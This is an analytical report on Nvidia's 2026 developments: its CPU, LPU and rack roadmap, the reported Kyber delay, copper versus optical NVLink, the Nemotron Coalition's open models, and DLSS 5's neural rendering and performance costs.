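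Nvidia named the Rosa CPU after Rosalind Franklin, whose X-ray images helped reveal the structure of DNA. Tom's Hardware expects Rosa to focus on single-threaded speed and notes that it would arrive two years after Vera, half of Nvidia's previous interval between CPUs. Nvidia has not said how many cores Rosa will have.

The LP35 LPU adds the 4-bit format NVFP4, so the 2-trillion-weight model from Nvidia's projections would fit into about eight racks instead of 16 if the chip has as much SRAM as Groq 3. The LP40 replaces Groq's own links with NVLink. Today, when GPUs and LPUs share each layer, every intermediate result passes through an FPGA and an Ethernet network. A direct NVLink connection could shorten those transfers. It is still unclear how the LPU's fixed timetable would work on a network it shares with GPUs.

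Nvidia gave few details about BlueField-5, ConnectX-10 and Spectrum-7 beyond their names, except that Spectrum-7 will have co-packaged optics. InfiniBand is missing from the roadmap. The Next Platform takes this as a sign that Nvidia expects AI data centers to choose Ethernet, but not as the end of InfiniBand.

### Old names for new racks

The roadmap Nvidia showed at GTC 2025 ended with Feynman in 2028. A year later, Huang added details but did not extend it past 2028. The rack names make the two versions hard to compare because Nvidia changed how it counts GPUs in them. In 2025 it began counting dies instead of packages, as SemiAnalysis explained at the time, and Nvidia later went back to counting packages.

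| GTC 2025 | GTC 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin NVL144 | Vera Rubin NVL72 | Only the name |
| Rubin Ultra NVL576, one Kyber rack | Rubin Ultra NVL144, one Kyber rack | New name and a rebuilt rack |
| – | Rubin Ultra NVL576, eight Oberon racks | New system with an old name |
| Feynman with the Vera CPU | Feynman with the Rosa CPU | New CPU |
| – | Feynman NVL1152, eight Kyber racks | New system |
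| – | LP30, LP35 and LP40 | New line of chips |

heise online's *Kyber Rack* (2026) traces the number 576 in the 2025 name to 144 packages of four dies. The NVL576 of 2026 was to have 576 packages, which at four dies each makes 2,304 dies.

Nvidia rebuilt Kyber between the two conferences. The 2025 prototype had 72 blades with two GPUs each, and the 2026 version has 36 blades with four GPUs each. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure* (2025) put the rack's power at up to 600 kilowatts. Nvidia's March article on the POD contains no power figure for Kyber.

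### How far copper reaches

An electrical signal fades as it travels along a copper wire, and the receiver can read it only if enough of it is left. Engineers measure the loss in decibels, so the longest usable wire is

$$\text{reach} = \frac{\text{loss the receiver can tolerate}}{\text{loss per meter}}$$

Faster signals have higher frequencies, which weaken more per meter. Losses in the metal grow with the square root of the frequency, and losses in the insulation grow in proportion to it. If Nvidia doubled a wire's data rate without changing the encoding, its reach would shrink by between 29 and 50 percent.

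Copper's reach limits an NVLink group to the GPUs that fit within a few meters of its switches. Kyber packs more GPUs into that space, but Patel and colleagues think this approach is near its limit. Feynman also needs more bandwidth per GPU. *Nvidia CPO roadmap positions TSMC COUPE for next AI infrastructure wave* (Chen, 2026) reports that NVLink bandwidth will rise from about 130 terabytes per second in a Blackwell rack to more than 1,000 in a Feynman rack. With 144 GPUs, that is about 7 terabytes per second each, twice Rubin's March figure. According to Patel and colleagues, Nvidia couldn't double the speed of its electrical lanes again, so it would need about twice as many of them.

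The switches set a second limit on the number of GPUs. By Patel and colleagues' count, each Rubin Ultra GPU in a Kyber rack has 72 lanes, one to each of 72 switch chips, and each switch chip has 144 lanes, one to each GPU, so there are no lanes left for a 145th GPU. A larger group needs a second layer of switches to connect the racks, and Nvidia uses optical links over that distance.

### What light costs

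Nvidia avoids optics where it can because they use a lot of power, as a rough calculation for the NVL576 shows. For all 576 GPUs to send at full speed to other racks, the links between racks must carry 8,300 terabits per second in each direction. This takes about 5,200 pluggable transceivers of 1.6 terabits per second on each of the two layers of switches. At an assumed 25 watts each, the transceivers on both layers draw 260 kilowatts in total, or 17 percent of what eight Vera Rubin NVL72 racks draw at 190 kilowatts each. Co-packaged optics, which Nvidia already sells in its Ethernet switches, would reduce this to about 50 kilowatts if the fivefold saving per port that Nvidia claims also holds for NVLink.

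Optical parts also fail more often than copper wires, which have no lasers or electronics. If each of the 10,400 transceivers failed once in 500 years on average, an NVL576 would lose one every two and a half weeks.

Nvidia has a working 576-GPU prototype called Polyphe, built from Blackwell GPUs. Patel and colleagues say it uses pluggable transceivers, which cost too much for such a system to be economical. Co-packaged optics should be cheaper in large volumes, but Nvidia still has to reach those volumes. The Next Platform argues that only Nvidia buys enough to do so.

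Nvidia therefore plans to keep most of NVLink on copper:

| System | Inside each rack | Between racks |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin NVL72 | Copper | – |
| Rubin Ultra NVL72 and NVL144 | Copper | – |
| Rubin Ultra NVL576 | Copper | Optics |
| Feynman NVL72 and NVL144 | Copper | – |
| Feynman NVL1152 | Probably copper | Optics |

The table follows Patel and colleagues' best estimate from March. The last row is uncertain because Huang told financial analysts that the NVL1152 would be "all CPO", meaning co-packaged optics throughout, while Nvidia mentions optics only for the links between racks in its article on the POD. Patel and colleagues side with the article but warn that a plan for 2028 is likely to change.

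For later systems, Nvidia is working on moving the optics even closer to the processor. *Nvidia unveils optical interposer chip prototype for future AI servers* (Rojas, 2026) describes a prototype that Nvidia presented in October. Its optical parts sit on the interposer, the piece of silicon that connects the chips in a package, so electrical signals travel a shorter distance. The work is still research, with no product date.

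### What "on track" leaves out

On July 5, SemiAnalysis reported on X that Nvidia had delayed the Kyber NVL144 by more than a year, to 2028. The cause was the midplane, the circuit board that replaces the NVLink cables between GPUs and switches. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) cites trade analyses that describe the board as 78 layers thick and nearly a square meter in area, with wires no more than 25 micrometers apart. Every link between GPUs in the rack runs through it. Without it, the rack would need more than 20,000 cables.

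Nvidia had a stopgap, the NVL72x2, which joined two Oberon racks back to back with copper. According to *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*, 龙's Chinese account of the posts, Nvidia canceled it because cloud companies objected to the unusual design and the extra work of running it. SemiAnalysis also expected the NVL576 to arrive late or in small numbers. Patel and colleagues had already written in March that it would serve mainly for tests, although Nvidia calls it the "flagship" Rubin Ultra system.

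The GPU shrank as well. Nvidia dropped the version of Rubin Ultra with four dies for one with two, which has about half the performance. These reports together change what a customer could buy in 2027:

| | Vera Rubin NVL72, 2026 | Rubin Ultra NVL144, as planned in March | Rubin Ultra NVL72 with two dies per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU packages | 72 | 144 | 72 |
| 4-bit compute, sparse | 3.6 exaflops | 14.4 exaflops | about 3.6 exaflops |
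| HBM | 20.7 TB | about 144 TB | about 37 TB, if memory per GPU also halves |

Unless Nvidia makes each die faster, the largest single rack of 2027 would have about the same peak compute as a Vera Rubin rack, instead of four times as much. It would still have more memory, which helps with long conversations.

Nvidia told Tom's Hardware, "Our roadmap is intact," but did not answer follow-up questions about whether it meant the original roadmap or a revised one. Tu (2026), in *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact*, reported that Nvidia denied the rumor and that Taiwanese suppliers didn't expect a Kyber delay to affect the chips themselves. On July 15, Huang promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin but did not address Kyber (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*).

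Almost all the evidence for the delay comes from SemiAnalysis, but the firm has been right about this platform before. In March, Patel and colleagues described an LPX tray with 16 LPUs while Nvidia was showing one with eight, and Nvidia later switched to 16. SemiAnalysis also expected Rubin's memory to be slower than advertised, and Nvidia lowered the figure. Nvidia's denials don't include a date for Kyber or the number of dies in Rubin Ultra.

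Kress's wording in Nvidia's November results is just as general. Kerravala understood from the earnings call that Rubin Ultra is still due in 2027 and Feynman in 2028. Vera Rubin shipped in 2026 as promised, so the GPU names and years still match the roadmap. But if SemiAnalysis is right, the Kyber rack is not on track, and Rubin Ultra will be half the chip that Huang announced.

The delay matters most for large MoE models, which exchange data between GPUs in every layer. Without Kyber or the NVL576, these exchanges have to stay within 72 GPUs or use the much slower network between racks. SemiAnalysis thinks this gives AMD's MI500X and a future Google TPU a chance to connect more chips than Rubin Ultra can.

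### Building for a rack two years away

Nvidia has published a roadmap with yearly releases since late 2023. According to The Next Platform, it does so because a large data center needs money, land, power, cooling and machines at the same time, and the first four take years to arrange. A builder who knows only about the current rack may build a hall that can't power or cool the next one.

Kyber, for example, raises the voltage at which racks distribute power. Today's racks use about 50 volts. At that voltage, a 600-kilowatt rack would need 12,000 amperes, more than twice the 5,000 that the power rails in Nvidia's current racks can carry. At 800 volts, it would need only 750. In October 2025, about two years before Kyber was due, Nvidia announced that more than 20 companies were showing parts and power systems for 800-volt data centers.

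When Nvidia shares its plans early, other companies also bear the cost of a mistake. A supplier that built a production line for Kyber's midplane may have to wait an extra year for orders, and a data center with 800-volt power may have no rack that needs it. After the July report, suppliers' shares fell in Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Hong Kong, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's Kyber NVL144 reportedly pushed back more than a year*, though analysts attributed most of the drop to profit-taking. Builders who stay with Oberon face less risk, because Nvidia designed the Rubin Ultra NVL72 and NVL576 around the same type of rack as Vera Rubin.

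### Does a new GPU every year make the old one worthless?

Buyers spread the cost of a server over the years they expect to use it, and they worry that a new generation every year could make that period too long. Suppose a cloud company pays $6 million for a rack and writes it off evenly over six years. After two years, its accounts still value the rack at $4 million. If the rack's market value had fallen by 75 percent, in line with the analysis that Lockwood cited, it would be worth $1.5 million. The company would then have to record a loss of $2.5 million or hope that the rack earns more than the market suggests. A neocloud that borrowed against the rack could owe more than the hardware is worth.

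Nvidia replies that old GPUs keep earning money because they run every kind of model. Huang cited rising prices for Ampere GPUs in March, and Kress did the same for Hopper in November. So far, these prices contradict the forecast of a rapid decline.

But Huang's argument about power favors replacing racks earlier. If a site can't get more electricity, every old rack uses power that a new one could turn into more tokens, so the owner may want to replace it long before it breaks. Both arguments can hold while GPUs are scarce, because an owner who can't get a new rack has no reason to switch off an old one. Once supply catches up, sites without spare power would probably be the first to replace their old racks.

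Publishing the roadmap does little to reduce the value of existing racks. An older rack loses value when a better one arrives, whether or not Nvidia announced it in advance, and a buyer who knows the date can write the old rack off faster or negotiate a lower price. The changes reported in July even help companies that bought a Vera Rubin NVL72 in 2026. If Rubin Ultra has only two dies and Kyber comes in 2028, the new rack their competitors can buy in 2027 will have more memory but roughly the same peak compute.

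## The Nemotron Coalition for open models

Nemotron is Nvidia's family of language models, which anyone can download and run for free. On March 16, 2026, at GTC, Nvidia announced the Nemotron Coalition, a group of AI companies that would help it build the next generation, Nemotron 4. Nvidia earns nothing from the models themselves, but earns money when people buy or rent its hardware to run them. By December, the coalition had grown from eight members to at least 14, but Nvidia had not yet released a Nemotron 4 model.

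The main models that Nvidia had released or scheduled by then vary widely in size:

| Model | Weights | Release | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | June 2026 | Planning and the hardest reasoning in an agent's work |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt | 74 billion, of which each token uses 9 billion | October 2026 | Text and images |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 30 billion, of which each token uses 3 billion | By December 2026 | Text |
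| Nemotron 3.5 Decision | 8 billion | Planned for mid-December 2026 | Quick choices, such as which tool an agent should use |
| Nemotron 4 Super | – | Planned for early 2027 | Agents that work on coding or office tasks for a long time |

### Eight companies and one base model

In its announcement, Nvidia (2026) named eight founding members and what it expected from each:

| Member | Main business | Expected contribution |
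|---|---|---|
| Black Forest Labs | Image and video generators | Work with images and video as well as text |
| Cursor | A code editor with AI agents | Performance requirements from real use, and evaluation datasets |
| LangChain | Software for building agents | Reliable tool use and reasoning over many steps |
| Mistral AI | Language models | Development of large, efficient models |
| Perplexity | AI search | Expertise in model development |
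| Reflection AI | Open language models | Work on dependable open systems |
| Sarvam | Language models for India | Models for local languages, especially for speech |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Language models and a service for adapting them | Collaboration on data |

Nvidia supplies the computing power through its DGX Cloud service. The first project is a base model that Nvidia is developing with Mistral. A base model has learned to continue text but not yet to follow instructions or use tools. Most of the other members' data, tests and expertise are for post-training, the second stage, which trains the model to do both. Nvidia then builds the Nemotron 4 models on the result, and other companies can adapt them further.

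Most of the promised contributions are vague. Nvidia writes that members "may contribute" data, evaluation methods, research and experts, and only Cursor's entry describes something an outsider could later check for. Several members sell models that compete with Nemotron and, according to the announcement, will keep developing them. These members have a reason to hold back their best data, since a rival could download the finished model without contributing anything. In return, members get some influence over the training and may also get early access, as the Korean company NAVER Cloud did with Nemotron 3 Ultra shortly before it joined.

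Nvidia promised to "open source" the joint model but named no license or date. It also did not say whether it would publish the data that members contribute. There is a good reason to keep some of that data private. If Cursor's evaluation tasks were public, they could end up in the training data of later models, which would then score well by reproducing memorized answers.

### What "open" covers

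Companies use the word "open" for very different kinds of model releases. A developer may publish only the weights, or publish them under a license that forbids commercial use.

| Part | What it lets others do | What Nvidia has released for Nemotron |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model and train it further | Downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models |
| Training data | Check what the model learned from, or train a different model | Datasets for pre-training and post-training |
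| Code and recipes | Repeat the training steps with the same settings | Recipes, and the NeMo software libraries |
| License | Use, change and redistribute the rest legally | OpenMDW-1.1 for Lightning and Bolt |

Nvidia describes Nemotron models as having "open weights, datasets and recipes". Its download page for Lightning lists OpenMDW-1.1, a permissive license from the Linux Foundation written for AI models. Unsloth AI's *NVIDIA-Nemotron-3.5-Bolt-74B-A9B-GGUF*, a converted copy of Bolt, has the same license and links to Nvidia's datasets for both stages of training.

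This is more than many developers of open models release. Still, others might not be able to reproduce a Nemotron model exactly, because the linked datasets may not contain everything Nvidia used. Developers often can't republish copyrighted text even if they trained on it.

Two Asian companies use different parts of Nemotron. Viettel AI is fine-tuning Nemotron 3 Super for a legal service in Vietnam, which requires the weights and a license that permits the use. NAVER Cloud is training its own model, HyperClova-X Next, with Nemotron's architecture and datasets, which it couldn't do with the weights alone. In November, Nvidia added an open chemistry dataset and post-training recipes for researchers who want to build scientific agents.

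### Why a chip company gives models away

A company that uses a closed model usually pays the model's developer per token and has no say in which chips run it, while one that downloads a model has to buy or rent the hardware. At half a byte per weight, Nemotron 3 Ultra takes up 275 gigabytes, almost all the memory of a Rubin GPU, so a private copy with any KV cache needs at least two GPUs.

Open models therefore help Nvidia sell to customers that have no AI laboratory of their own. Woollacott (2026), in *TrendAI targets open weight model gains with Nvidia Nemotron deal*, reports that TrendAI's customers can run its security AI entirely on infrastructure they control. Governments are also a market. According to The Next Platform's *The Open Agentic AI World According To Nvidia*, Nvidia wants to use Nemotron 3 Ultra to help every country build "sovereign AI", meaning systems that the country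 itself controls. Delgado (2026), in *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access*, makes the same case for desktop machines, which let buyers keep their data and avoid per-token fees.

Not all of this demand is new, however. Many closed models also run on Nvidia GPUs, so when a customer switches from one of them to Nemotron, Nvidia may sell more GPUs to one company and fewer to another. Nvidia gains most from organizations whose previous model ran on another company's chips and from those that would not otherwise have used AI, for example because they can't send their data to an outside service.

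Nvidia can also tune its models to its own hardware. It offers Lightning in NVFP4, the 4-bit format that Blackwell and Rubin GPUs calculate with directly. Nemotron 3.5 Decision suits the Groq racks. At one byte per weight, its 8 billion weights fill the 16 LPUs in one LPX tray, so two trays would hold the model with plenty of memory to spare. Nvidia announced it on December 1, the same day it advertised the LPX for decision models.

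But this tuning doesn't restrict users to Nvidia hardware. Unsloth AI's copy of Bolt is in a format for llama.cpp, a program that also runs on CPUs and on chips from Apple and AMD. The open license allows such conversions, so Nvidia keeps its advantage only while its hardware runs the models better.

Efficient models also need less hardware for each token. A GPU running Lightning reads about 1.5 gigabytes of weights to produce one token for one user, compared with about 15.5 gigabytes for a dense model with 31 billion weights at the same precision. A customer who switches to Lightning could need far fewer GPUs, so Nvidia profits only if cheaper tokens lead people to use many more of them.

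Even so, a small increase in sales would cover the cost of the models. *NVIDIA's Nemotron Coalition* (Niels, 2026), a post on a software company's blog, puts Nvidia's investment at $26 billion over five years, or $5.2 billion a year. Nvidia's announcement doesn't include that figure. With a gross margin of about 75 percent, Nvidia would need some $6.9 billion in additional sales a year to cover the investment, or 1.6 percent of its data center revenue at the October quarter's rate.

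### Chinese models and customers with their own chips

Niels presents the coalition as a Western alternative to the Chinese open models that many companies run on their own servers. Nvidia has moved toward similar language. In March, Huang spoke of AI "shaped with the world", and the founding members included companies from France, Germany and India. In December, Nvidia presented its new open models as a way to "advance U.S. technology leadership". 凤凰网's *英伟达发布Nemotron 4 Super开源模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Kari Briski, Nvidia's vice president for open models, making the same point.

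Companies outside China run Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen on Nvidia GPUs, so these Chinese models do not in themselves hurt Nvidia's sales. Nvidia even used all three to show how fast Vera Rubin is. But Nvidia was not counting on any sales of data center processors to China, so Chinese developers have good reason to design their models for domestic chips. If the most popular open models ran best on those chips, Nvidia could lose customers in other countries as well. A strong open model of its own would give Nvidia some protection.

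The coalition may also be a hedge against Nvidia's largest customers. Hyperscalers account for more than half of Nvidia's data center revenue, and several of them, including Google, Amazon and Microsoft, design their own AI chips. If most people used AI through a few closed services, the companies behind them could move more of the work to their own chips. Open models spread demand over thousands of smaller buyers, few of whom could afford to design a chip. Nvidia has not given this explanation itself; it is an inference from the company's interests.

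Nvidia can't openly take sides against closed models, because their developers buy a lot of its hardware. Nvidia's *The Future of AI Is Open and Proprietary* argues that businesses will combine open and proprietary models, with specialized models for different tasks. Perplexity already does this with a router that sends some tasks to fine-tuned open models and others to proprietary ones.

Demand for local hardware may matter more if the cloud market weakens. *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington, including Nemotron 4 Super* (Martindale, 2026) connects Nvidia's December push for local models with a fall in cloud GPU rents in Asia after the United States closed smuggling routes to China. Colette Kress told analysts in November that rents were rising, but they could fall in Asia while rising overall.

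All of these reasons depend on open models staying legal and easy to get. Some critics want to restrict them because developers can't recall published weights and users can remove a model's safeguards. *Nvidia leads new Open Secure AI Alliance to build shared cybersecurity defenses* (Chen, 2026) describes a group of more than 40 companies that opposes such restrictions and develops open security tools. Nvidia also leads this alliance, but the alliance is separate from the Nemotron Coalition and doesn't build the Nemotron 4 base model.

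### What had come out by December

The coalition's clearest result so far is its contribution to Nemotron 3 Ultra, which Nvidia released on June 4. Nvidia credits the coalition in general terms but doesn't say what each member contributed. Ultra is separate from the joint model announced in March. Nvidia had already promoted Ultra at GTC, where Huang said it would be "the best base model the world's ever created".

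In March, Nvidia gave no release date for the base model it is building with Mistral, and the model appears not to have come out by early December. The first model to use it, Nemotron 4 Super, was due in early 2027, with a larger Ultra version and a cheaper Lightning version to follow.

The coalition has added members faster than models. H Company, NAVER Cloud, Nous Research and Prime Intellect joined in June to help with data, training environments and evaluation. The cybersecurity companies ReversingLabs and Veracode joined in December. 凤凰网 also lists Databricks and CrowdStrike as participants, which would bring the total to 16. No member is known to have left, although Thinking Machines Lab has continued to release its own open models, including Inkling 2 Mini.

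The models' quality is hard to judge from Nvidia's figures. In June, Nvidia claimed that Ultra runs "up to 5x faster" and makes complex agent tasks up to 30 percent cheaper, but did not name the model it was comparing Ultra with. The cost figure is more useful to customers, but it is smaller than the speed figure suggests. If Ultra generated the same number of tokens five times as fast on the same hardware, the computing cost would fall by 80 percent. The two figures may come from different tests, or Ultra may need more tokens to finish a task.

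Nvidia again claims a fivefold increase in speed for Nemotron 4 Super, this time with "frontier accuracy". 凤凰网 gives the speed as "up to" five times on coding, math and multilingual benchmarks, also without a baseline. Independent testers can't compare Super with the leading open models until Nvidia releases it. They can already test Nemotron 3 Ultra, but it has only a fifth as many weights as Moonshot's Kimi K3, and Nvidia's June announcement gives no accuracy scores to compare with K3's.

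Nvidia's own examples suggest that Nemotron is not yet the obvious open model for the most demanding work. Delgado uses Meta's Muse Spark Open to show what a cluster of eight desktop machines can do. The price tiers on Nvidia's Vera Rubin product page use Qwen3, Kimi K2.5 and an enlarged version of OpenAI's gpt-oss, but no Nemotron model.

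## DLSS 5 and neural rendering in games

DLSS 5 is software for Nvidia's GeForce graphics cards that uses a neural network to change the lighting and materials in a game's images while it runs. Nvidia announced it at GTC on March 16, 2026, and released it on September 3 in one game, *NBA 2K27*. Jensen Huang presented DLSS 5 in a data-center keynote as a fusion of controllable 3D graphics and generative AI (Mujtaba, 2026, *NVIDIA DLSS 5 Announced*).

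### From extra pixels to new lighting

To show 60 frames per second, a game has to draw each one in under 17 milliseconds, while a film studio can spend hours on a single frame. DLSS (Deep Learning Super Sampling) began as a way to get more frames out of the same graphics card. Its main additions since then are:

| Version | Year | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| DLSS 1 | 2018 | Upscaling of low-resolution images |
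| DLSS 3 | 2022 | Generated frames between the ones the game draws |
| DLSS 3.5 | 2023 | Reconstruction of ray-traced light |
| DLSS 4.5 | 2026 | Up to five generated frames for each drawn frame |
| DLSS 5 | 2026 | New lighting and materials |

With upscaling in Performance mode, a game draws only a quarter of the pixels of a 4K image. A neural network fills in the rest, partly from earlier frames, using motion vectors that record how far each point in the image has moved since the last frame. Nvidia (2026) reported that players in a blind test by the German site ComputerBase preferred upscaled images to full-resolution ones in all six games.

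Frame generation makes motion look smoother, but the game still responds to the player only in the frames it renders itself. Ray reconstruction helps games that trace rays of light through a scene but have time for only a few rays per pixel, which makes the image grainy. A neural network estimates what many more rays would have shown.

Nvidia claims that DLSS 4.5 can produce 23 of every 24 pixels. This figure applies when the game draws a quarter of the pixels in one of every six frames, which is one pixel in 24.

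Neural rendering, the use of AI models to create pixels, was not new in March, as Tom's Hardware's *We got a first look at Nvidia's DLSS 5* points out. But upscaling and ray reconstruction try to reproduce a correct image, the one the game would have drawn with more time. HotHardware's *NVIDIA DLSS 5 Launches Thursday With NBA 2K27, Here’s What To Expect* (2026) notes that DLSS 5 has no such reference. Its additions depend on what it learned in training about realistic skin, hair or light.

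### One frame in, one frame out

The network is a diffusion transformer, a type of model that can also generate pictures and videos from text. According to HotHardware, Nvidia based it on a much larger video model. The smaller version can no longer create a scene from a prompt, but it runs fast enough for a game. Each frame goes through these steps:

1. The game draws the frame, usually at low resolution, and DLSS upscales it.
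2. DLSS 5 takes the colors of the upscaled image and the motion vectors.
3. The network recognizes faces, hair, fabric and light sources in the image.
4. It produces an image of the same size with different lighting and materials. Light may shine through a character's ears, for example, or a shadow may deepen where a collar touches the neck.
5. If frame generation is on, it adds frames between the altered ones.

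Nvidia names only color and motion vectors as inputs in its launch article and says the network infers the rest from the image. HotHardware thinks the network can also use data the game engine stores about each surface, such as depth and roughness.

Ordinary video models produce frames in batches, which helps them keep a face the same from one frame to the next. A game can't wait for a batch, because the next frame depends on what the player does. DLSS 5 handles one frame at a time and always gives the same output for the same input. That prevents random changes, but a face could still flicker if a slight turn of the head made the network shade it differently. Nvidia relies on the motion vectors to prevent this.

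Developers can adjust the result in several ways:

| Control | Effect |
|---|---|
| Choice of model | Three versions of the network with different looks, which a studio can vary by scene |
| Structure Intensity | Strength of fine detail, such as small shadows, reflections and light inside skin |
| Tone Intensity | Strength of changes to overall light and color; zero keeps the game's own colors |
| Automatic masks | Separate settings for characters and their surroundings |
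| Engine masks | Separate settings for objects the developer marks, such as glassware or foliage |

Players can only turn DLSS 5 on or off.

### What Nvidia showed in March

The March demonstration needed two GeForce RTX 5090s, Nvidia's fastest gaming cards. One drew the game and the other ran only the neural network, according to an eyewitness report on TechSpot. Nvidia planned to release a version that runs on a single card.

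Huang called DLSS 5 "the GPT moment for graphics". Nvidia (2026) promised it for the fall, at up to 4K resolution, and named 15 games that would support it. Five are Bethesda's *Starfield* and *The Elder Scrolls IV: Oblivion Remastered*, Capcom's *Resident Evil Requiem*, Ubisoft's *Assassin's Creed Shadows* and Warner Bros.' *Hogwarts Legacy*. The other ten, mostly from Chinese and Korean studios, include *Where Winds Meet*, *Phantom Blade Zero* and *AION 2*.

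Oliver Mackenzie, a reviewer at Digital Foundry, which specializes in analyzing game graphics, said the DLSS 5 demo was probably the most impressive game demo he had seen there, according to Wccftech's *I Don’t Think I’ve Seen a Demo Quite as Astonishing*. He thought *Starfield* looked flat and a generation old without DLSS 5, but resembled a game with full ray tracing when it was on.

Galaxus describes players as split between praising DLSS 5 and calling it "AI slop", a term for low-quality AI-generated material. The best-known example was Grace Ashcroft, the heroine of Capcom's *Resident Evil Requiem*, whose face looked noticeably different with DLSS 5 on. Tom's Guide's *I pixel-peeped DLSS 5* expressed doubts about Capcom's faces and the lighting in *Hogwarts Legacy*, and suggested that the studios might tone both down. Players were still divided by May, according to a poll reported by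 TweakTown, and many wanted to see DLSS 5 in their favorite games before deciding.

### Same polygons, different face

Edward Liu, who leads Nvidia's applied deep-learning research, answered critics in GamesBeat's *Nvidia’s DLSS 5 looks compelling in NBA 2K with performance improvements*. He said that the images keep the game's original polygons, the flat shapes that make up a 3D model, and that artists decide how strong the effect is.

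The answer about polygons is true, since DLSS 5 works on a flat image that the game has already drawn and cannot change them. But that answer doesn't address the complaint, because a face also gets its character from shading. Darker hollows under the cheekbones or redder lips can make someone look older, or as if they were wearing makeup, even when every polygon stays in place.

TechSpot's *This Is How DLSS 5 Actually Performs (According to Nvidia)* describes the limits of DLSS 5 in Nvidia's examples. Blocky objects stay blocky, blurry textures stay blurry, and coarse reflections stay coarse. The network can add shadows where surfaces meet, but it bases them on its training and doesn't trace any light, so it could add a plausible shadow that the lights in the scene would not cast.

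The answer about artists' control is stronger, at least for official releases. Peter Kavic, a senior producer at *NBA 2K27* developer Visual Concepts, said the studio used a mask to adjust the effect on players pixel by pixel, out of respect for their likenesses. Todd Howard of Bethesda and Jun Takeuchi of Capcom had already endorsed DLSS 5 in Nvidia's March announcement. In May, Capcom also defended its design of Grace, according to TweakTown.

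TechSpot argues that once a studio chooses to include DLSS 5, the result is part of its artistic intent, like any other graphics setting. The studio does seem responsible for the result, but DLSS 5's controls mainly determine where the network acts and how strongly. An artist who dislikes how it renders a cheek can try another model, weaken the effect or mask the cheek, but can't specify exactly how the cheek should look.

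Studios cannot control what modders do. A version of DLSS 5 leaked shortly before the release, and modders added it to many games, often at full strength. Engadget's *NVIDIA's DLSS 5 adds subtle details to NBA 2K27* calls some of the results in *Control* and *Final Fantasy VII Remake* "horrific". These results are poor evidence of how the games' developers would have used DLSS 5.

Nvidia had changed its message by the time of the release. TechSpot estimated that about half of the presentation dealt with preserving artists' intent. It also found the examples Nvidia showed just before the release drastically milder than those from March, which suggests that the critics were right about the strength of the effect.

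### The release and the first games

DLSS 5 arrived slightly earlier than promised and runs on a single card, but only in the GeForce RTX 50 series. It came first to *NBA 2K27*, which was not among the 15 games named in March. *Hogwarts Legacy* followed on November 5, and *War Thunder* and *Where Winds Meet* were due in mid-November, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Nvidia DLSS 5* (2026). On November 12, Nvidia's *A New Dawn in the Cloud* (2026) still listed those last two as coming. *Resident Evil Requiem* and *Starfield*, which drew a lot of attention in March, are not among these four games.

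DLSS 5 also runs on PCs with Nvidia's RTX Spark chip and through the top tier of GeForce NOW, Nvidia's game-streaming service. Nvidia told Notebookcheck that it plans to support the older RTX 40 series after tuning the software for the RTX 50 series (*Nvidia DLSS 5 on an RTX 5090 laptop*, 2026). Modders have already run DLSS 5 on cards as old as the RTX 20 series. The RTX 20 and 30 series lack hardware for the 8-bit numbers its neural network uses, so DLSS 5 would probably run too slowly on them to be useful.

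### What each frame costs

Nvidia advertised up to 370 frames per second at 4K on an RTX 5090. Frame generation produced five of every six frames, so the GPU rendered only about 62 per second, with upscaling in Performance mode.

TechSpot tested *NBA 2K27* at release without frame generation, switching DLSS 5 on and off. The network adds a nearly fixed time to every frame:

$$\text{frames per second} = \frac{1000}{t_{\text{game}} + t_{\text{DLSS 5}}}$$

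with both times in milliseconds. At 4K, an RTX 5090 needs 5.2 milliseconds to draw a frame and another 7.9 for DLSS 5, which gives 76 frames per second instead of 192. The last column estimates the frame rate if the network took half as long.

| Card and resolution | DLSS 5 off | DLSS 5 on, September | Time for DLSS 5 | On, if twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090, 4K | 192 | 76 | 7.9 ms | 109 |
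| RTX 5080, 4K | 185 | 53 | 13.7 ms | 82 |
| RTX 5070, 4K | 124 | 33 | 22.1 ms | 52 |
| RTX 5070, 1440p | 217 | 67 | 10.2 ms | 103 |
| RTX 5060 Ti 16GB, 1440p | 165 | 50 | 14.1 ms | 76 |

Digital Foundry also found that an RTX 5090 lost more than half of its performance, according to Notebookcheck's *First DLSS 5 game tested*.

Lowering settings or using stronger upscaling, the usual ways to speed up a demanding game, doesn't help much with DLSS 5, because DLSS 5 processes the image after upscaling, at the full output resolution. Even if an RTX 5070 drew the rest of the frame instantly, it would reach only 45 frames per second at 4K with the September version.

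Nvidia says it made DLSS 5 five times as fast between March and September. If that refers to the neural network alone, the March version would have taken about 40 milliseconds per 4K frame on an RTX 5090, or 25 frames per second on a card running nothing else. The demonstration may have used a lower resolution, or Nvidia may have included the move from two cards to one in the speedup.

Nvidia released a faster DLSS 5 network on October 16, first in *NBA 2K27*, according to its article *DLSS 5 Comes To Hogwarts Legacy & RTX Spark* (2026). The new network has 24 percent fewer parameters, and Nvidia says it takes half the time to run and uses 20 percent less graphics memory. TechSpot's *DLSS 5 Just Got a Lot Faster, but Is It Worth Using?* found it nearly twice as fast, with little change in image quality. Nvidia claims 1.4 times the earlier network's frame rate in *NBA 2K27*, which matches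 the estimate for the RTX 5090 in the table. Even with the faster network, turning on DLSS 5 would reduce that card's frame rate at 4K by 43 percent.

Frame generation can hide the lower frame rate but not the slower response. Nvidia's figure of 233 frames per second for the RTX 5080 at 4K implies that the game draws only 39 frames each second, so about 26 milliseconds pass between frames that can reflect a button press. Tom's Guide's *I tested DLSS 5 in NBA 2K27 on a mid-range gaming laptop* reports that menus and replays suddenly felt sluggish on a laptop with an RTX 5070 Ti.

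### Is the difference worth it?

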